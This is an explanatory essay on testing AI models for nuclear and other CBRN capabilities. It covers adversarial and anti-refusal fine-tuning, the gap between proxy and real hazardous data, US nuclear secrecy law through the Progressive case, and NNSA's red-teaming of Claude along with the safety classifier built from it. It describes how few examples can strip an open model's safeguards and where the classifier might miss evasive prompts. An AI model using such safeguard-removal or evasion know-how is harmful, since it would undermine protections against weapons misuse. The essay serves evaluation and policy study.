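# Legal and classification limits on testing AI models with real hazardous data

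## Why evaluators fine-tune models and what counts as hazardous data

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI model could help someone cause severe harm, for instance by planning a biological attack or breaking into computer networks. AI companies run these tests before releasing a model, and government institutes and specialist contractors also run some of them. Many of the tests concern chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, and the law restricts some of the material that would make these tests realistic. Hazardous data is information that would itself help someone build or use a weapon of mass harm. It includes state secrets, laboratory records that a company may not show to some of its foreign employees, and papers openly available in university libraries.

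An evaluator who only questions a finished model needs fairly little hazardous data. But evaluators often train the model further before testing it, which requires more.

### What a test of the released model misses

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller, chosen set of data or tasks. It changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its answers. When a developer publishes the weights for download, making the model "open-weight", anyone with suitable computers can fine-tune it without the developer seeing. Developers of such models have often estimated the danger by counting how many unsafe requests the model refuses. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), a team at OpenAI, objected in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that these counts describe only the released version, while a determined attacker could use a modified one.

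Wallace and colleagues distinguish two things such an attacker might do. Anti-refusal training teaches the model to comply with requests it would have refused. It adds little or no knowledge and seems to take very little data. The second key update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), an expert survey of the evidence, notes that fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples can reverse techniques meant to make open models resistant to misuse. Domain-specific training tries to make the model better at the dangerous subject, and the choice of data matters a great deal. A model tuned for ordinary biology or security work may also improve at the harmful kind by accident. According to the same update, people have already fine-tuned numerous open-weight models to perform harmful tasks or to disable their safeguards.

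*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint document of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, ranks the actors who might remove a model's safeguards by their skill and resources. The lowest rank is ordinary users with off-the-shelf bypass tools, and the highest is groups whose expertise, proprietary data and computing power compare with the developer's own. A capable team can strip the safeguards once and republish the result for everybody else, which makes the ranks less important. The developer also cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded. Tse and colleagues conclude that evaluators should judge an open-weight model by what a well-resourced actor could extract from it through fine-tuning.

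The problem is milder for closed models, where the developer keeps the weights and can withdraw access, but it still exists. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) points out that companies let customers fine-tune some closed models through an online interface. Outside evaluators often get less access than those customers. Many can only send questions and read answers, sometimes for under a week, which raises the chance of a false negative, where the test misses a capability the model has.

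Fine-tuning is one form of capability elicitation, which means using prompting, tools or further training to draw out the most a model can do, so that a test does not understate its abilities. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) sets the standard at the effort "a motivated bad actor would carry out". It also concedes that nobody can say where to stop, because some further technique will always raise the score. When an evaluator or developer fine-tunes a model to imitate such an attacker, this is called adversarial fine-tuning.

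Tse and colleagues say that ordinary question-and-answer tests give only a lower bound on worst-case behaviour, while simulated attacks give a tighter upper bound. This overstates what simulated attacks show, because a fine-tuning run shows only what one attack achieved with one set of data, and a better attack with better data might achieve more.

### The inability argument

Developers use these tests to support the inability argument, which is that a model is safe to release because it cannot do the dangerous thing, even when someone tries to make it. *Safety Cases* (2024), an early and detailed treatment, compares such a model to a robber who will not steal a diamond because he is an infant. It compares a model that could do harm but for the developer's restrictions to a robber in jail. Publishing the weights lets others remove those restrictions, so a developer who does that has to rely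 much more on inability.

The argument has several steps. A red team (people who play the attacker) lists ways in which someone could use the model to cause an unacceptable outcome. The team then designs proxy tasks, which are safe to run and which a model must be able to pass if it is to carry out any of those plans. Nobody asks a model to help make a real weapon; the evaluator might instead give it a set of questions about the relevant biology. Next, the evaluator fine-tunes the model on the proxy tasks and finds that it still fails them. From here the developer must defend three further premises:

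- fine-tuning reliably brings out whatever ability the model has;
- the model will stay incapable as it learns or as other people modify it;
- the red team is about as inventive as real attackers would be.

The data matters for the first two premises. *Safety Cases* gives several reasons why fine-tuning might fail to reveal an ability, including training examples that were too few or too uniform. It also acknowledges that someone could later train an open model on data that gives it new capabilities. The claim covers such people too. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) gives an example of this kind of claim, that a system is "not capable of causing serious harm, regardless of how it is modified or used", which includes modification with data the evaluator has never seen.

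Evaluators who cannot or will not train a model on hazardous data use proxy data instead, which is harmless or public material that exercises similar skills. This substitution is in addition to the use of proxy tasks, which replace the test itself. Either substitution can mislead on its own, but the law on hazardous data applies most directly to the training data.

### The inference gap

Suppose one scale measures how well a model does at the dangerous task. Let *B* be the model's base capability before any extra training, *p* the gain from fine-tuning on proxy data, *r* the gain from fine-tuning on real hazardous data, and *T* the threshold above which the model counts as dangerous. For the inability argument to succeed, this must hold:

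*B* + *r* < *T*

The evaluator, having trained on proxy data, has measured something else:

*B* + *p* < *T*

The second line implies the first only if real data helps no more than proxy data does, or helps more by a small enough amount. Subtracting *B* + *p* from both sides of the first line shows how small:

*r* − *p* < *T* − (*B* + *p*)

The right side is the margin by which the fine-tuned model fell short of the threshold, which the evaluator can calculate from the test results. The left side is the advantage of real data over proxy data. The evaluator usually does not know this advantage, because measuring it would require training on the real data.

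In an example with invented numbers, the danger threshold is 70 points, and a model scores 50 before fine-tuning and 58 after fine-tuning on proxy data. The developer accurately reports that the model stays 12 points below the threshold even after adversarial fine-tuning. Real data, however, would have added 25 points and brought the model to 75. The developer's claim is true for *p* but not for *r*, because the 17 extra points from real data exceed the 12-point margin. If the model had started at 40, the same gains would have brought it to 48 and 65, and the conclusion would have held in both cases. This is why *Safety Cases* asks developers to demonstrate a wide "margin of safety", which leaves more room for uncertainty about *r*.

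Addition is a simplification because a strong model may gain less from the same data than a weak one, and the gain also depends on how long and how skilfully the model is trained. *r* also need not exceed *p*, because proxy data may be cleaner and more plentiful than real data, and a model trained on most of the public literature may already have learned what a restricted file contains.

A fair objection to the first inequality is that attackers face restrictions too. If only a few governments hold a document, the gain from training on it is weak evidence of what a terrorist group could do, and a state that holds it probably needs the model's help least. So *r* is best read as the gain from the best data that the attacker in question could get. This reading helps the evaluator most with closely held secrets and much less with proprietary data, which Tse and colleagues expect the best-resourced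 actors to have.

Evaluators rarely get to measure both gains, but one experiment comes close. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained a model that learns patterns in proteins much as a chatbot learns patterns in words, leaving out viral proteins and their close relatives. They then fine-tuned it on laboratory measurements of how mutations affect proteins, once with 122 sets of measurements from non-viral proteins and once with those plus 13 viral sets. They tested how well each fine-tuned version ranked the effects of mutations in viral proteins held back from training.

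The filtered model began with a rank correlation of 0.141, where 1 would be a perfect ranking. Harmless data raised it to 0.214, a gain of 0.073 (*p*), and mixed data raised it to 0.236, a gain of 0.095 (*r*). An evaluator confined to harmless data would therefore have seen about three quarters of the gain from mixed data. Harmless data closed 63% of the gap between the filtered model and a model that had never had its viral data removed, and mixed data closed 82%. On a second collection of viral measurements, harmless data closed 33% of the gap and mixed data 51%, so harmless data produced only about two thirds of the gain. Training on the missing viral proteins themselves closed the gap entirely, but that training was longer and of a different kind, so the comparison is loose.

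Proxy data produced much of the improvement, so a fine-tuning test without hazardous data is still useful. But the remaining shortfall could not have been predicted from the proxy runs alone, and it differed between the two test collections. I would not apply these fractions to a chatbot and nuclear weapons. The protein data was public, and, as Maiwald and colleagues say, the scores measure skill with viral proteins, not the ability to cause harm. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats fine-tuning for harm as a necessary part of worst-case assessment for open-weight models, but calls it unclear how to estimate the worst case rigorously.

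### Five kinds of hazardous data

"Hazardous data" covers material in very different legal positions, and an evaluator's options depend on which kind is at stake.

Public but dual-use data, such as published papers on disease-causing organisms and public databases of viral proteins, is open to anyone and has both peaceful and harmful uses. Proprietary or unpublished data is information a company or laboratory keeps to itself, such as internal methods, failed experiments and confidential safety test results. It may be no more dangerous than public data, but it can lack a legal protection. Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel (2025), in *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity*, explain that US export rules exempt certain published information but generally not a company's private information.

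Export-controlled data is information that a person may hold in their own country but may need a licence to pass to foreigners, such as technical knowledge about producing certain pathogens and toxins. Controlled but unclassified data is government-related information that is not formally secret but must still be protected under laws or official policies, such as some assessments of weak points at chemical plants. Classified data is information that a government has formally made secret and shows only to cleared staff, meaning people it has vetted and authorised. US law is stricter about nuclear-weapon information, which it treats as secret from the moment it exists, whoever produces it.

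These kinds overlap. An unpublished laboratory method can be both proprietary and export-controlled, and publication can move a document from one kind to another. The kinds also do not rank data by danger, because legal status reflects who may have the data, and a public dataset could well teach a model more than a secret memo. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and Hanke, 2026) proposes an ordering that does track *r*, sorting pathogen data into five levels by how much each type would add to a model's worrying capabilities.

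### Five acts that a law may cover

"Using hazardous data in an evaluation" is several acts, and a rule may forbid one of them while leaving the rest alone.

1. Holding the data: obtaining it and storing it on one's own machines.
2. Training on it, which means copying it into a computing system that other people may run, and perhaps leaving traces of it in the weights.
3. Generating or judging outputs. A model trained only on public text may still produce an answer that the law restricts, and an expert who marks the answer correct has confirmed it.
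4. Sharing data, outputs or results with colleagues. Under US export rules a conversation in one office can count as an export if one of the people in it is a foreign national.
5. Publishing: the findings, the test questions, the training data or the fine-tuned weights.

Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* observes that debate over AI and export controls has centred on chips and model weights and has largely neglected what models produce. Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel note that a model trained entirely on public datasets can combine them into something that may count as new controlled information. A competent evaluator deliberately tries to elicit such output, so avoiding hazardous training data does not settle the evaluator's legal position.

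Sharing material with other evaluators is also distinct from publishing it. Charnock and colleagues warn that detailed test transcripts may contain hazardous information, which is a reason to restrict them even among evaluators. Researchers can also choose which parts of their work to publish. Wallace and colleagues and Maiwald and colleagues both described their experiments publicly but did not release the fine-tuned weights.

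Pairing each of the five kinds of data with each of the five acts gives 25 combinations. The cases that follow can be examined by asking which combinations a law covers and whether, for each one, the law forbids the act, only slows it, or allows it but evaluators choose not to do it.

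## The Progressive case and US nuclear secrecy law

Only one court has squarely tested the US rule that nuclear-weapon information is secret from the moment it exists, in a 1979 case about a magazine article. The judge had to decide whether a text could be secret even though its author had never held a security clearance. The same question arises with a language model that learned physics from public text.

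### Howard Morland's article

Howard Morland was a freelance writer with an economics degree and a few undergraduate science courses. Over about six months, he worked out how a hydrogen bomb functions by visiting weapons plants, interviewing scientists and government employees, and reading published material. He usually told people who he was and what he was doing. He described his findings in an article for The Progressive, a left-wing monthly, titled "The H-Bomb Secret: How We Got It, Why We're Telling It".

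In February 1979 the magazine sent the article to the Department of Energy, which runs the US nuclear weapons programme, and asked it to check the technical details. Officials replied that much of the text was Restricted Data, the legal term for this automatically secret information. They offered to help rewrite those parts, but the editors declined, and on 8 March the government sued to stop publication.

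The magazine's lawyers argued that anyone who searched diligently could find the same facts. The government conceded that some of the facts were public, but said the danger lay in presenting "certain concepts never heretofore disclosed in conjunction with one another". In a sworn statement for the government, the physicist Hans Bethe said that the design ideas in the manuscript did not appear in the public literature. Theodore Postol, who worked at a government laboratory, gave a sworn statement for the magazine that a competent physicist could derive them from an encyclopedia article.

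Judge Robert Warren (1979), in *United States v. Progressive, Inc*, sided with the government and issued a preliminary injunction, an order that stops an act until the court makes a final decision. He said the article contained concepts that he could not find in the public realm. He also gave weight to Morland's skill in sorting relevant facts from irrelevant ones and asking the right questions. He compared Morland to G. I. Taylor, a physicist who calculated the power of the first nuclear explosion from a photograph in *Life* magazine.

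Warren thought the article might spare a medium-sized country some dead ends and bring it to a hydrogen bomb sooner. An AI evaluator would call this uplift, meaning the help a tool gives someone with a harmful task, though here it would go to a state rather than a novice. Warren did not think the article would let anyone build the bomb in a basement, because that takes a large industry and many skilled people.

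The judge then compared the two mistakes he could make. Wrongly silencing the magazine would damage press freedom, but that error could later be reversed. Wrongly letting it publish "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all". This comparison is about the size of the two harms and includes little about how probable each was. He also had to distinguish his case from the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, in which the Supreme Court let newspapers print a secret history of the Vietnam War. He thought the most important difference was that Congress had passed a specific statute on nuclear information.

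The court heard part of the case in closed session. The magazine's lawyers accepted security clearances to read the classified evidence, but could not tell their clients what it contained. Morland and the editors refused clearances because the accompanying agreements would have limited what they could publish. Later a researcher found two detailed weapons reports on the library shelves at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs. The government said it had declassified them by mistake. In June Warren refused to lift the injunction, ruling that the error did not put the reports in the public domain.

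On 16 September a Wisconsin newspaper, the *Madison Press Connection*, printed a letter from Chuck Hansen, a computer programmer who had pieced together his own account of the bomb from public sources. The government then dropped the case as moot. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit dismissed the appeals on 1 October in *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979). According to The Progressive, the article ran as the cover story in November. No higher court ruled on whether the injunction had been lawful.

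Another amateur got this far before Morland. In 1976, John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate, designed a nuclear weapon on paper using only public information, according to *AI “Born Secret”?*, a legal analysis by Zhang and Henderson from Princeton University. They write that the government classified his work and made it illegal to distribute.

### What the Atomic Energy Act forbids

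The statute in the Progressive case was the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. It defines Restricted Data as all data concerning the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons; the production of special nuclear material (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium); or the use of that material to produce energy. Read literally, this definition covers a good deal of ordinary reactor engineering, most of which the government declassified long ago.

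The definition excludes only data that the government has declassified or otherwise removed from the category. It makes no exception for information that a private person worked out or that is already in print. Lawyers therefore call Restricted Data "born secret". Other government information becomes classified only when an official decides to classify it.

The Act does not punish every dealing with this data, and the state of mind that a prosecutor must prove differs between offences.

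- The U.S. Code's *Communication of Restricted Data* provision applies to anyone who passes the data to another person, including someone who holds it lawfully. A person who intends to injure the United States or to help a foreign nation risks life imprisonment. A person who only has "reason to believe" that the data will serve such a purpose risks ten years in prison and a fine of $50,000.
- The U.S. Code's *Receipt of Restricted Data* provision applies to acquiring the data, again with a penalty of up to life, but only where the person intends to injure the United States or help a foreign nation.
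- The U.S. Code's *Disclosure of Restricted Data* provision applies to insiders, including present and former employees of government contractors. They commit an offence by knowingly passing the data to an unauthorised person when they know, or have reason to believe, that it is Restricted Data. A prosecutor need not show any hostile purpose.

None of these provisions makes it a crime merely to work the information out. The Act requires intent to convict someone who receives the data, although Zhang and Henderson summarise it as if "reason to believe" were enough. The intent requirement helps an evaluator whose model unexpectedly produces something secret. The insider provision is less helpful to evaluators. Read literally, it could cover employees of large AI developers because these companies sell services to federal agencies, even if they do no nuclear work.

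The Attorney General can also ask a court for an injunction against someone who is about to break the Act. The government used this power against the magazine, and Warren held that publishing an article counts as communicating its contents.

### What lawful access requires

To see nuclear-weapon designs lawfully, a person first needs a security clearance, usually the Energy Department's Q clearance, which is granted after a background investigation. The person must also need the particular data for an assigned task (the "need to know" rule). The data must stay in buildings and on computers that the government has approved for it, which rules out the ordinary commercial data centres where AI companies train their models.

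*Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a memorandum from the Institute for Law & AI, mentions a permit system that regulates access to Restricted Data. The permits are for businesses that need the data for civil uses of atomic energy, such as making reactor fuel. An evaluator could not use one to get weapon designs.

Some nuclear information is unclassified and still carries restrictions. Unclassified Controlled Nuclear Information includes security measures at government nuclear sites and some weapon-design details that were once secret. Safeguards Information concerns the physical protection of civilian plants and materials. Holders may share either kind only with people who need it for their work, though those people do not need a Q clearance. An evaluator who tests whether a model could help plan an attack on a power plant is more likely to run into these categories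 than into Restricted Data. (Formerly Restricted Data, despite its name, is still classified. It mostly concerns how the armed forces store and use nuclear weapons.)

A separate Energy Department regulation, Part 810, governs American help to foreign nuclear programmes, including the transfer of unclassified technology for reactors, enrichment and reprocessing. Some transfers are generally authorised, and others need specific approval from the Secretary of Energy. As with other US export rules, sharing such technology with a foreign colleague in an American office can count as a transfer abroad. An AI company with an international staff might therefore lawfully own a reactor file but be unable to put it in a shared training folder. Part 810 exempts information that is already public, but the definition of Restricted Data has no such exemption.

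### Obtaining the data and training on it

A private company might want to fine-tune a model on real weapon designs to measure the gain *r*, which it cannot do with proxy data. It could not buy or request the designs, because any official or contractor who handed them over would commit an offence. The company would have to bring its model into a government-approved facility and have cleared people do the work. Alternatively, cleared officials can question the model without training it on secret data, as the government's nuclear security agency has done with Anthropic's Claude.

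A company might also collect Restricted Data by accident, such as by downloading large parts of the web for training. The June 1979 ruling suggests that a document the government had released in error would still be Restricted Data. The company would lack the hostile intent that the receipt offence requires, but it could still be at legal risk if it passed the document on after learning that it contained Restricted Data.

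No court has decided how the law would treat model weights trained on Restricted Data. The communication provision covers any "document, writing, sketch, photograph, plan, model, instrument, appliance, note, or information involving or incorporating" such data. Congress wrote this in 1954, so "model" presumably meant a physical one. But "information involving or incorporating" Restricted Data is broad enough to cover weights from which a user could recover the designs. The company would then have to keep the weights in the approved facility and could not publish them or show them to uncleared colleagues.

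Zhang and Henderson apply the same idea to models not trained on secrets. They argue that open weights might be born secret if they contain nuclear information that the public can retrieve. They suggest that the status might apply only to the weights that encode the information, although nobody can yet reliably separate those from the rest. A closed model might not be secret itself if its developer can stop it from revealing the information, in which case only the outputs would be secret.

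This distinction between open and closed models is sensible policy, but it does not fit the statute well. A filter affects whether the developer communicates the information, but it does not remove the information from the weights, and the definition of Restricted Data has no exception for data behind a filter. Adversarial fine-tuning is also a problem because it is often meant to remove the restraints that the closed model's lighter treatment depends on. It could therefore be lawful to offer a closed model to customers but unlawful to share the evaluator's modified copy.

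### When the model works it out from public text

LawAI thinks that if a model trained only on public text reconstructs part of a weapon design, the result could be Restricted Data. Zhang and Henderson agree, and they see a "high chance" of liability for an output that combines public sources.

The Progressive case supports them less firmly than they suggest. The government made the argument about combining concepts, and Warren did not have to rely on it alone, because he also found that the article contained vital concepts that were not public. His ruling therefore does not establish that summarizing published facts well makes the summary secret. The ruling fits better with a model that infers something new, as Taylor did from his photograph.

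Even if an output is Restricted Data, the law covers sharing it only if the person who shares it meets the mental test. An American tester who reads an answer in a closed room and reports it to the company's safety team has little reason to expect that a foreign state will use it. Publishing the transcript or releasing the weights would be very different. Zhang and Henderson argue that Warren largely assumed "reason to believe" once he had decided the information was harmful. They add that AI companies' public warnings about nuclear risk could count against the companies in the same way.

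That would be perverse, since a company could reduce its legal exposure by saying less about danger. The facts also differ. Warren found that officials contacted the editors twice before the lawsuit and told them that publication would help other nations. A developer who had received no such notice could argue that a general worry about future models is not a reason to believe anything about a specific output.

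More immediately, uncleared testers cannot tell whether the model has succeeded. In 1979, according to Warren, public sources suggested several possible designs for a hydrogen bomb, but none correctly described the type that the United States used. A tester with only public sources could see that an answer was plausible but could not check it against the right one. They might raise an alarm over a confident but wrong answer, or dismiss an accurate one as another guess. Even in a test without fine-tuning, the evaluator would have no reliable score and so could not say how far the model is from the danger threshold.

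Asking the government for the correct answer is also a problem, because confirming a guess reveals a secret. The magazine had asked the Energy Department to check Morland's accuracy, and the government responded by suing. During the case, scientists at Argonne National Laboratory complained that the government's sworn statements had tacitly confirmed that his design was largely right, which nobody could have deduced from unclassified material. A cleared expert who marked a model's answers one by one and returned the marks to the company would reveal secrets in the same way. The government can give a general judgement more safely, but the company learns less from it.

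### Why the Act may be weaker than it looks

The main legal objection is the First Amendment's protection of free speech. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, explain that courts presume that a government order against publication, known as a prior restraint, is unconstitutional. To overcome this presumption, the government must show that publication will cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage. They doubt that speculative risks from AI would meet this standard. The government has a stronger case against publishing nuclear-weapon designs, because it has ample evidence of what the bombs do.

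The free-speech objection is also weaker for weights than for text. Mark and Scher expect courts to protect text that people produce with a language model, but probably not the model's weights, because weights instruct a machine and don't convey ideas between people. LawAI makes a similar point about export controls. If both are right, a developer's free-speech defence is weakest for publishing weights, which cannot be undone.

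The Progressive ruling's value as precedent is disputed. It came from a single trial judge at a preliminary stage, and it does not bind other courts. The appeal ended without a decision after someone else had published the supposed secret. Parker's (2009) encyclopedia entry, *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)*, nevertheless holds that the opinion continues to guide judges on classification. Another judge could find it persuasive, and there is no contrary ruling to cite. Even if the ruling is weak precedent, the statute's born-secret provisions stand until Congress or the Supreme Court decides otherwise, as Mark and Scher say.

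Prosecutors have rarely used the Atomic Energy Act's criminal provisions. Mark and Scher describe the case of Ben-Ami Kadish, whom the government arrested in 2008 for passing about 150 documents to an Israeli contact. Some contained Restricted Data, but prosecutors charged him with espionage rather than under the Act. A public trial over secrets risks exposing more of them, so officials often prefer to deal with leaks quietly. An AI developer is therefore more likely to get a call from the Energy Department than to be indicted.

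LawAI ranks the Act seventh among eleven groups of existing powers that the US government might use to oversee advanced AI, and calls it "somewhat less promising". It considers whether the Energy Department could require permits for models that fail certain safety criteria by declaring that they are likely to produce Restricted Data. LawAI expects free-speech challenges to this scheme, and thinks the government might struggle to show in advance that a developer had reason to believe its model would harm the country.

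That ranking concerns a licensing system for the whole industry. It has little bearing on whether an employee commits a crime by emailing a single transcript, so it should not reassure an evaluator very much. Because the law is unsettled and the sentence could be ten years, a company's lawyers will probably advise staff not to probe for weapon designs without government involvement. Zhang and Henderson observe that a few large developers may settle such matters through informal talks with officials, while smaller ones have no clear process. They want the government to publish thresholds and guidance. They also wonder whether secrecy is still the right tool if models can reconstruct what it protects, and suggest that it may be better to control later steps toward a weapon.

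### The United Kingdom

British law has no general rule that makes nuclear-weapon information secret from the moment it is created, whoever produces it. The Official Secrets Act 1989 mainly binds officials, government contractors and people who receive leaks from them, so it would not obviously apply to someone who worked from public sources. The Atomic Energy Act 1946 restricts passing on information about plants that produce or use atomic energy, but not information that is already lawfully public. The Anti-terrorism, Crime and Security Act 2001 makes it an offence to disclose information that might endanger the security of nuclear sites or materials, if the person intends to endanger it or is reckless about doing so. It also lets ministers restrict disclosures about uranium enrichment. None of these laws clearly covers a weapon design that a model had derived from textbooks.

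## The US nuclear agency's tests of Anthropic's Claude

A private company cannot lawfully obtain nuclear weapon designs, and testers without clearances cannot tell whether a model's answer about one is right. Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models, dealt with both problems by taking its models to the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), whose officials already know the answers. The NNSA is a semi-autonomous agency within the Department of Energy that maintains the US nuclear stockpile and works against the spread of nuclear weapons.

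NNSA staff first examined Claude itself, and the results are not public. The agency and Anthropic then built a program to detect worrying conversations about nuclear weapons, and Anthropic published the program's test scores. Those scores measure the program's performance, but they are easily mistaken for evidence of Claude's knowledge.

### Red-teaming in a top-secret cloud

NNSA began testing Claude 3 Sonnet in April 2024. Axios made the tests public that November in *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info*. The agency's red team looked for ways someone could misuse the model, such as to develop weapons. The pilot then moved on to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic had released in June, and was due to run until February 2025. Anthropic used an existing partnership with Amazon's cloud computing business, AWS, to prepare Claude for government use. Anthropic believed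 that nobody had run a frontier model (one of the most capable available) in a top-secret environment before.

The setting matters because a tester's questions can reveal as much as the model's answers. A physicist who knows a real design will ask pointed questions and press harder when the model gets close to it. On Anthropic's commercial servers, people without clearances could have seen those questions. Inside a secure environment, NNSA's experts can ask them and compare each answer with what they know. This solves the problem of grading answers that involve Restricted Data, but only for the people inside.

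Anthropic did not disclose the findings, and Axios attributed this to the sensitivity of the work. Scores for individual answers could have revealed secrets, but Anthropic did not release an overall verdict either. It said it planned to share its findings with scientific laboratories and other organisations so that they could run their own tests.

In October 2024 President Biden told the Energy Department and other agencies to test AI models for safety in classified settings. Axios wrote that it was unclear whether such partnerships would survive the change of administration. Anthropic's partnership with NNSA did, at least at first. In August 2025 Anthropic said it was still working with NNSA on evaluations and announced the program they had built together.

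### How information crossed the boundary

The program is a classifier, which labels conversations as worrying or harmless. In a longer account, Anthropic compares it to the spam filter in an email inbox. NNSA knew what a worrying conversation looks like but had to keep some of that knowledge classified. Anthropic had real conversations but had to protect its users' data. The two worked around these restrictions in steps:

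1. NNSA used what it had learned from a year of red-teaming to write a list of risk indicators. These are signs that distinguish talk of developing weapons from talk of nuclear energy, medicine or policy. NNSA wrote the list at a classification level that allowed Anthropic's staff to see it.
2. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier.
3. Anthropic took example prompts from NNSA and generated hundreds of synthetic ones, some worrying and some harmless, so that it did not have to use anyone's real conversation.
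4. Anthropic ran these prompts through the classifier and sent the results to NNSA, which checked that the scores matched the labels the prompts should have had.
5. Anthropic refined the classifier using NNSA's comments, and they repeated the cycle.

Anthropic does not state the list's classification level. The list is probably controlled but unclassified, because Anthropic runs the classifier on a commercial product and has offered its approach to competitors. There would still be good reason to keep the list from the public, since its warning signs would show someone trying to build a bomb what to avoid typing.

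Checking the labels could have leaked secrets, as grading a model's answers would. NNSA reduced this risk by confirming whether questions sounded like weapons work, which reveals less because it does not confirm that any particular answer is correct.

This arrangement could leave a gap in the classifier, however. If the clearest sign that somebody is making real progress toward a bomb is secret, NNSA could not have put it on a list for uncleared staff, and Anthropic could not have built it into the classifier. The test would not expose the gap, because the synthetic prompts came from examples that NNSA was also free to share. This is the proxy data problem again, except that here some people know how much the substitute leaves out but cannot say. NNSA could privately run secret prompts through the classifier, but neither NNSA nor Anthropic has said that this happened.

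### What the classifier's scores mean

In the test on synthetic prompts, the classifier detected 94.8% of the worrying prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones. Anthropic reports that 96.2% of the classifier's labels were correct overall, the source of the 96% in headlines. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* puts the number of prompts at more than 300.

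The classifier therefore missed 5.2% of the worrying prompts. In *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats*, Axios originally described this figure as the share of harmless conversations wrongly flagged, but later corrected the story. The difference matters because a miss could leave an attacker unnoticed, while a false alarm puts a student or a reactor engineer under suspicion.

Anthropic does not say how many of the prompts were harmless, but its percentages imply the answer. Let *h* be the share of worrying prompts. The classifier labelled 94.8% of those correctly and all of the rest, so:

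0.948*h* + (1 − *h*) = 0.962

This gives *h* = 0.038 / 0.052, or about 73%. Only about 27% of the prompts were harmless. One set of whole numbers that fits all the published figures is a test of 316 prompts:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worrying prompts | 219 | 12 | 231 |
| Harmless prompts | 0 | 85 | 85 |

These counts are a reconstruction, and the test could have been somewhat larger. But the claim of zero false alarms is probably based on fewer than a hundred harmless prompts.

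The true false-alarm rate could be above zero even though none of the 85 harmless prompts set off a false alarm. If the true rate is *f*, the chance of no false alarms in *n* harmless prompts is (1 − *f*)<sup>*n*</sup>. That chance falls to 5% when *f* is about 3/*n*, so statisticians use 3/*n* as a rough upper limit on the rate, with 95% confidence. For 85 prompts, the limit is about 3.5%. The calculation leaves out the worrying prompts because they cannot set off a false alarm. Including them, for a total of 316 prompts, would wrongly lower the limit to about 1%.

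With 12 misses in 231 prompts, the true miss rate for prompts of this kind could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 9%.

Both ranges are probably too narrow. The calculation treats each prompt as an independent sample of what users write, but Anthropic generated the prompts from a smaller set of NNSA examples, and many may resemble one another. Anthropic also refined the classifier after seeing earlier results, and does not say whether the final scores come from new prompts. A classifier usually does better on prompts that its builders have already used to improve it.

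### When dangerous conversations are rare

The effect of a 3.5% false-alarm rate depends on how many harmless conversations there are for each dangerous one. Suppose, hypothetically, that users have a million conversations on nuclear subjects and 100 of them are dangerous. At the measured detection rate, the classifier flags about 95 of the 100. The table shows what happens to the 999,900 harmless conversations at three possible false-alarm rates.

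| True false-alarm rate | False alarms | Share of flags that are real | Harmless test prompts needed to support this rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5% | about 35,000 | 1 in 370 | about 85 |
| 0.1% | about 1,000 | 1 in 12 | 3,000 |
| 0.01% | about 100 | 1 in 2 | 30,000 |

The last column assumes that none of the test prompts sets off a false alarm. Anthropic's result is therefore compatible with anything from mostly real alarms to nearly all false ones. The 3.5% is an upper limit, and the true rate may be far lower. The calculation also applies only to conversations on nuclear subjects, since requests on unrelated subjects, such as recipes, are much less likely to set off the classifier.

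The false-alarm rate soon turned out to be above zero in real conversations. When events in the Middle East drew attention to nuclear weapons, the classifier flagged people who were only discussing the news. Anthropic caught these mistakes with hierarchical summarization, a further step that reviews several flagged conversations together for more context. This step could make a high false-alarm rate tolerable. If it dismissed 99 in every 100 false alarms, the 35,000 in the table would fall to 350. Anthropic has not published how often the step dismisses false alarms or real threats.

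The classifier also correctly flagged deliberately worrying prompts from Anthropic's own red-teamers, who were testing Claude and did not know the company had switched the classifier on. This is better evidence than another synthetic test, because the red-teamers did not write their prompts to fit the list of indicators. However, they were not trying to evade a nuclear classifier, as a careful attacker would.

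Anthropic concludes that real-world use has confirmed that the classifier works, but it gives no detection rate or false-alarm rate for real traffic. Anthropic would struggle to measure the detection rate because nobody knows how many dangerous conversations went unnoticed. In August 2025, the classifier was an experimental addition that covered only a percentage of Claude's traffic. If that percentage were 10, the classifier would catch about 9.5% of all dangerous conversations, even if it performed as well as it did in the test.

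### What remains unknown about Claude

The classifier's scores do not measure whether Claude could help someone build a bomb. The classifier is meant to flag questions about weapons regardless of how good Claude's answers are. It also restricts Claude's use without showing that Claude is unable to help, so it gives no protection if someone steals the weights and runs Claude elsewhere.

By questioning Claude during red-teaming, NNSA's experts could judge *B*, the model's capability before any extra training, to the extent that skilled prompting can reveal it. But neither NNSA nor Anthropic has published a capability score or the threshold at which they would consider Claude dangerous. Nor has either said that anyone fine-tuned Claude on Restricted Data, which would be necessary to measure *r*, the gain from real hazardous data.

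The tests took place in a top-secret environment, but that does not show whether NNSA trained Claude on Restricted Data. A computer system approved for other top-secret material is not automatically approved for Restricted Data. Anthropic would also have had to give NNSA a version of Claude it could train, and might have had to leave the resulting weights behind. Until someone says otherwise, it is safest to assume that the red team only asked questions.

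The lack of fine-tuning in the tests is less of a shortcoming for a closed model than for an open-weight one, because the more likely danger is a person typing questions, which is what NNSA tested. It matters more if someone steals the weights, or if a developer wants to cite this kind of test to support releasing a model openly.

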